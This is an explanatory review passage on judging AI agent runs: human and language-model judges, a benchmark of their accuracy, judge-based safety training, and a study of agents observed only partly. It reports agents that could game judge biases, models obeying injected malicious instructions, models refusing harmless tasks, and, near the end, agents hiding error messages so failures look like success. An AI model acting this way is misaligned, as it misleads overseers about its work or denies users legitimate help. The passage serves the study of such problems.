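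People agree less about which conversation is more satisfying. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators judged each of 175 pairs of conversations between a user and an agent. When neither called a tie, they agreed 65% of the time. If both share the same underlying view but make independent mistakes in reporting it, each annotator's labels are correct about 78% of the time. Two language-model judges agreed with the annotators 76% of the time, close to the best possible under that assumption.

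*CoArena* (2026) applies a design similar to DSArena's to agents that operate a desktop computer. Users submit a task and choose between two agents' runs without knowing which agent produced each one.

### How well language models judge runs

Because having people read the runs is so expensive, researchers often ask a language model to compare them instead. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. Their test, Plan-RewardBench, came out that April and contains 1,171 pairs of runs.

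To build the pairs, the researchers had several language models attempt the same tasks repeatedly with the same tools. About 70% of the runs are unaltered. In another 8%, a program inserted a specific mistake, such as dropping the user's budget limit. The remaining 22% are mostly good runs that a language model made slightly worse by editing the agent's messages but not its tool calls, which comes close to the ideal of changing one thing at a time.

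Language models also produced the labels. Three judges scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median and sent serious disagreements for another review. They paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones and kept a pair only if a separate direct comparison confirmed the order. Two people then checked 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 for planning tasks to 0.86 for refusals. These figures don't measure how often they agreed with the models' labels.

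Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators. Six were reward models that score each run separately, three were models trained to compare answers and explain their choice, and twelve were general language models. The table shows how often the worst and best evaluators picked the run labelled as better.

| Task | Pairs | Worst evaluator | Best evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one user message, easy | 144 | 56% | 85% |
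| Planning, one user message, hard | 158 | 45% | 75% |
| Planning, several user messages, easy | 109 | 55% | 75% |
| Planning, several user messages, hard | 73 | 36% | 69% |
| Recovering from tool errors | 361 | 49% | 75% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 41% | 85% |
| No suitable tool available | 275 | 50% | 76% |

No evaluator averaged more than 70% accuracy across the seven groups. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but was right only 46% of the time on the hard planning tasks with several user messages. Qwen-Plus, the best overall, had also generated some of the runs, which may have raised or lowered its score. All the well-known general models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

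Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs shorter than 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that read both runs together. But this drop was probably measured on few pairs, because two runs together average about 13,000 tokens even in the hard planning group with several user messages. The number of turns had a less consistent effect. Language-model judges were right 60% of the time on runs of up to five turns and 66% on runs of more than 30, while the accuracy of the reward models that score runs separately fell from 57% to 52%.

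Evaluators made some systematic mistakes. They often preferred runs with unnecessary tool calls, gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and overlooked that the user had changed the request partway through. An agent trained on such judgments could raise its score by making unnecessary calls or repeating failed ones. The scoring instructions for planning tasks also don't cover asking permission before spending money, so both flight bookings could get full marks.

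Imperfect judges can still be useful. In another test, Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task four times and let a judge pick one attempt. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the score was 55.1, compared with 49.3 for picking at random and 61.5 for always picking the best attempt. Qwen-Plus was right about 70% of the time on Plan-RewardBench, yet it achieved about half of the possible improvement.

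A judge can also get the facts wrong even when it knows what to look for. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, asked language models to compare runs in Darkroom, a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent earns a point for every step it spends on a goal square. They told the models the rule and the goal's location, and listed the squares each agent had visited. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did badly, mainly because they miscounted the visits to the goal.

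Given the same instructions, GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. Dong and colleagues credit the use of tools. In a sample answer they show, ChatGPT wrote a short Python program that counted 68 visits in one run and 71 in the other. The test changed both the model and the tools, so we can't tell how much the code contributed. But a program is better suited to counting, and a judge of flight bookings could use one to add up prices or check dates.

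### Training on a model's choices

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, March 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method that uses a judge's comparisons as the training signal. At each step, the agent writes a plan, may add a safety check, and then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses the task.

The agent attempts each training task four times, which makes six possible pairs. GPT-4o compares the runs in each pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. A run gets 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and nothing for a loss. Since it has three opponents, its score is between 0 and 3. In one example from training, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy:

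| Run | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and reads a research file, then answers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Refuses | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Answers from general knowledge | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists common sound frequencies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The program adds as many as 2 points for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty for very long turns. It then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. The four comparison scores always average 1.5, even if all four runs are bad, so they measure only how good each run was relative to the others.

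If the judge only decides whether each run is appropriate, the program learns nothing when all four runs get the same verdict, but a comparison may still rank them. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a model with separate verdicts instead of comparisons, it followed malicious instructions hidden in tool results 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the main MOSAIC run. It also refused fewer harmful tasks (79% compared with 87%), but that difference was within the normal variation between MOSAIC runs.

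The researchers trained four models and tested them on tasks unlike those used in training. The table shows results before and after training. "Injected instructions" here are malicious instructions added to the user's request.

| Model | Refuses harmful tasks | Refuses harmless tasks | Obeys injected instructions | Completes harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
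| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 84% → 79% |

Phi-4 had been overcautious, and training made it more useful but less safe. The other three became harder to manipulate and also refused harmless tasks somewhat more often. Each row in the table comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times, its refusal rate ranged from 75% to 94% on harmful tasks and from 8% to 31% on harmless ones.

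The comparisons reflect the researchers' instructions and GPT-4o's own tendencies, not the preferences of any group of users. The researchers told GPT-4o to favour immediate refusal of harmful tasks and to prefer helping in ambiguous cases. Yet it ranked the refusal in the sound therapy example above two harmless answers. It also picked the run it saw first about 60% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias added noise without favouring any particular kind of run. The instructions don't mention asking before a purchase, so GPT-4o's choice between the two flight bookings would depend largely on its own tendencies.

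With the language model Kimi-K2 instead of GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B refused 24% of harmless tasks, compared with 11% in the GPT-4o run that Agarwal and colleagues chose for comparison. But some other GPT-4o runs also reached 24% or more, so the difference may not come from the judge.

Two other projects ask the judge for more than a choice. In *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, the judge compares two runs on one quality at a time, such as how well they followed instructions. In *ArenaFlow* (2026), a training method, the judge also names the steps it thinks decided each comparison, and training gives those steps extra credit. A judge's explanation, like a person's, may not give the real reason for its choice.

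### Choosing on an incomplete view

People reasonably preferred clips in which OpenAI's robot hand appeared to grasp an object, but the hand wasn't actually grasping it. If they had compared more clips from the same camera angle, they would have made the same mistake.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for agents whose work people see only in part. In its main example, an agent installs software and a person sees a log. The agent can run the installation in a way that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the person can't tell whether it failed or the agent never tried.

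The analysis assumes that the person compares what they believe happened:

P(the person picks log A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E[R | log A] − E[R | log B])))

Here E[R | log A] is the average reward of the runs that could have produced log A, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Suppose the person values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. If they think a log with no error message has a 10% chance of coming from a hidden failure, they value it at −0.6 and prefer it to a log with an error message 99% of the time. The reward model learns that hiding a failure is 4.4 points better than showing it, when it is actually 1 point worse. The log with no error message loses its advantage only if the person thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least five in six.

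Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better to the person than the best possible policy would, and the person overestimates it more. The opposite mistake, overjustification, happens when people are too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the person assumes that silence means nothing was done, the agent learns to produce a long log that the person doesn't want to read. An agent that, before each booking, described every airline it had searched might be doing the same.

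The paper proves that these are the main dangers when a given run always gives the person the same view. If the policy that looks best to the person looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds even with unlimited comparisons, and even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

One remedy is to include the person's beliefs in the reward model's loss. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases in which the usual method failed to learn the best policy. A program given the simulated person's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one success to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had been set to hide errors, so the program couldn't infer from the choices how much the person minded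 the hiding.

In practice, nobody knows exactly what people believe about the steps they can't see. When the choices are otherwise enough to determine the reward, small errors in modeling those beliefs cause only small errors in what the program learns. Lang and colleagues suggest learning a model of people's beliefs, perhaps limited to the features that matter to them, and making agents act cautiously when several reward functions fit the choices.

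People could also question the agent about what it did. This helps only if its answers reflect what it knows, and the researchers say getting such answers is an unsolved problem. A simpler proposal is to combine many comparisons of partial views with a few comparisons of complete ones, which take more work. For the flight bookings, most people could compare what the traveller saw, while a reviewer checked the full record of a small sample, including the payments.
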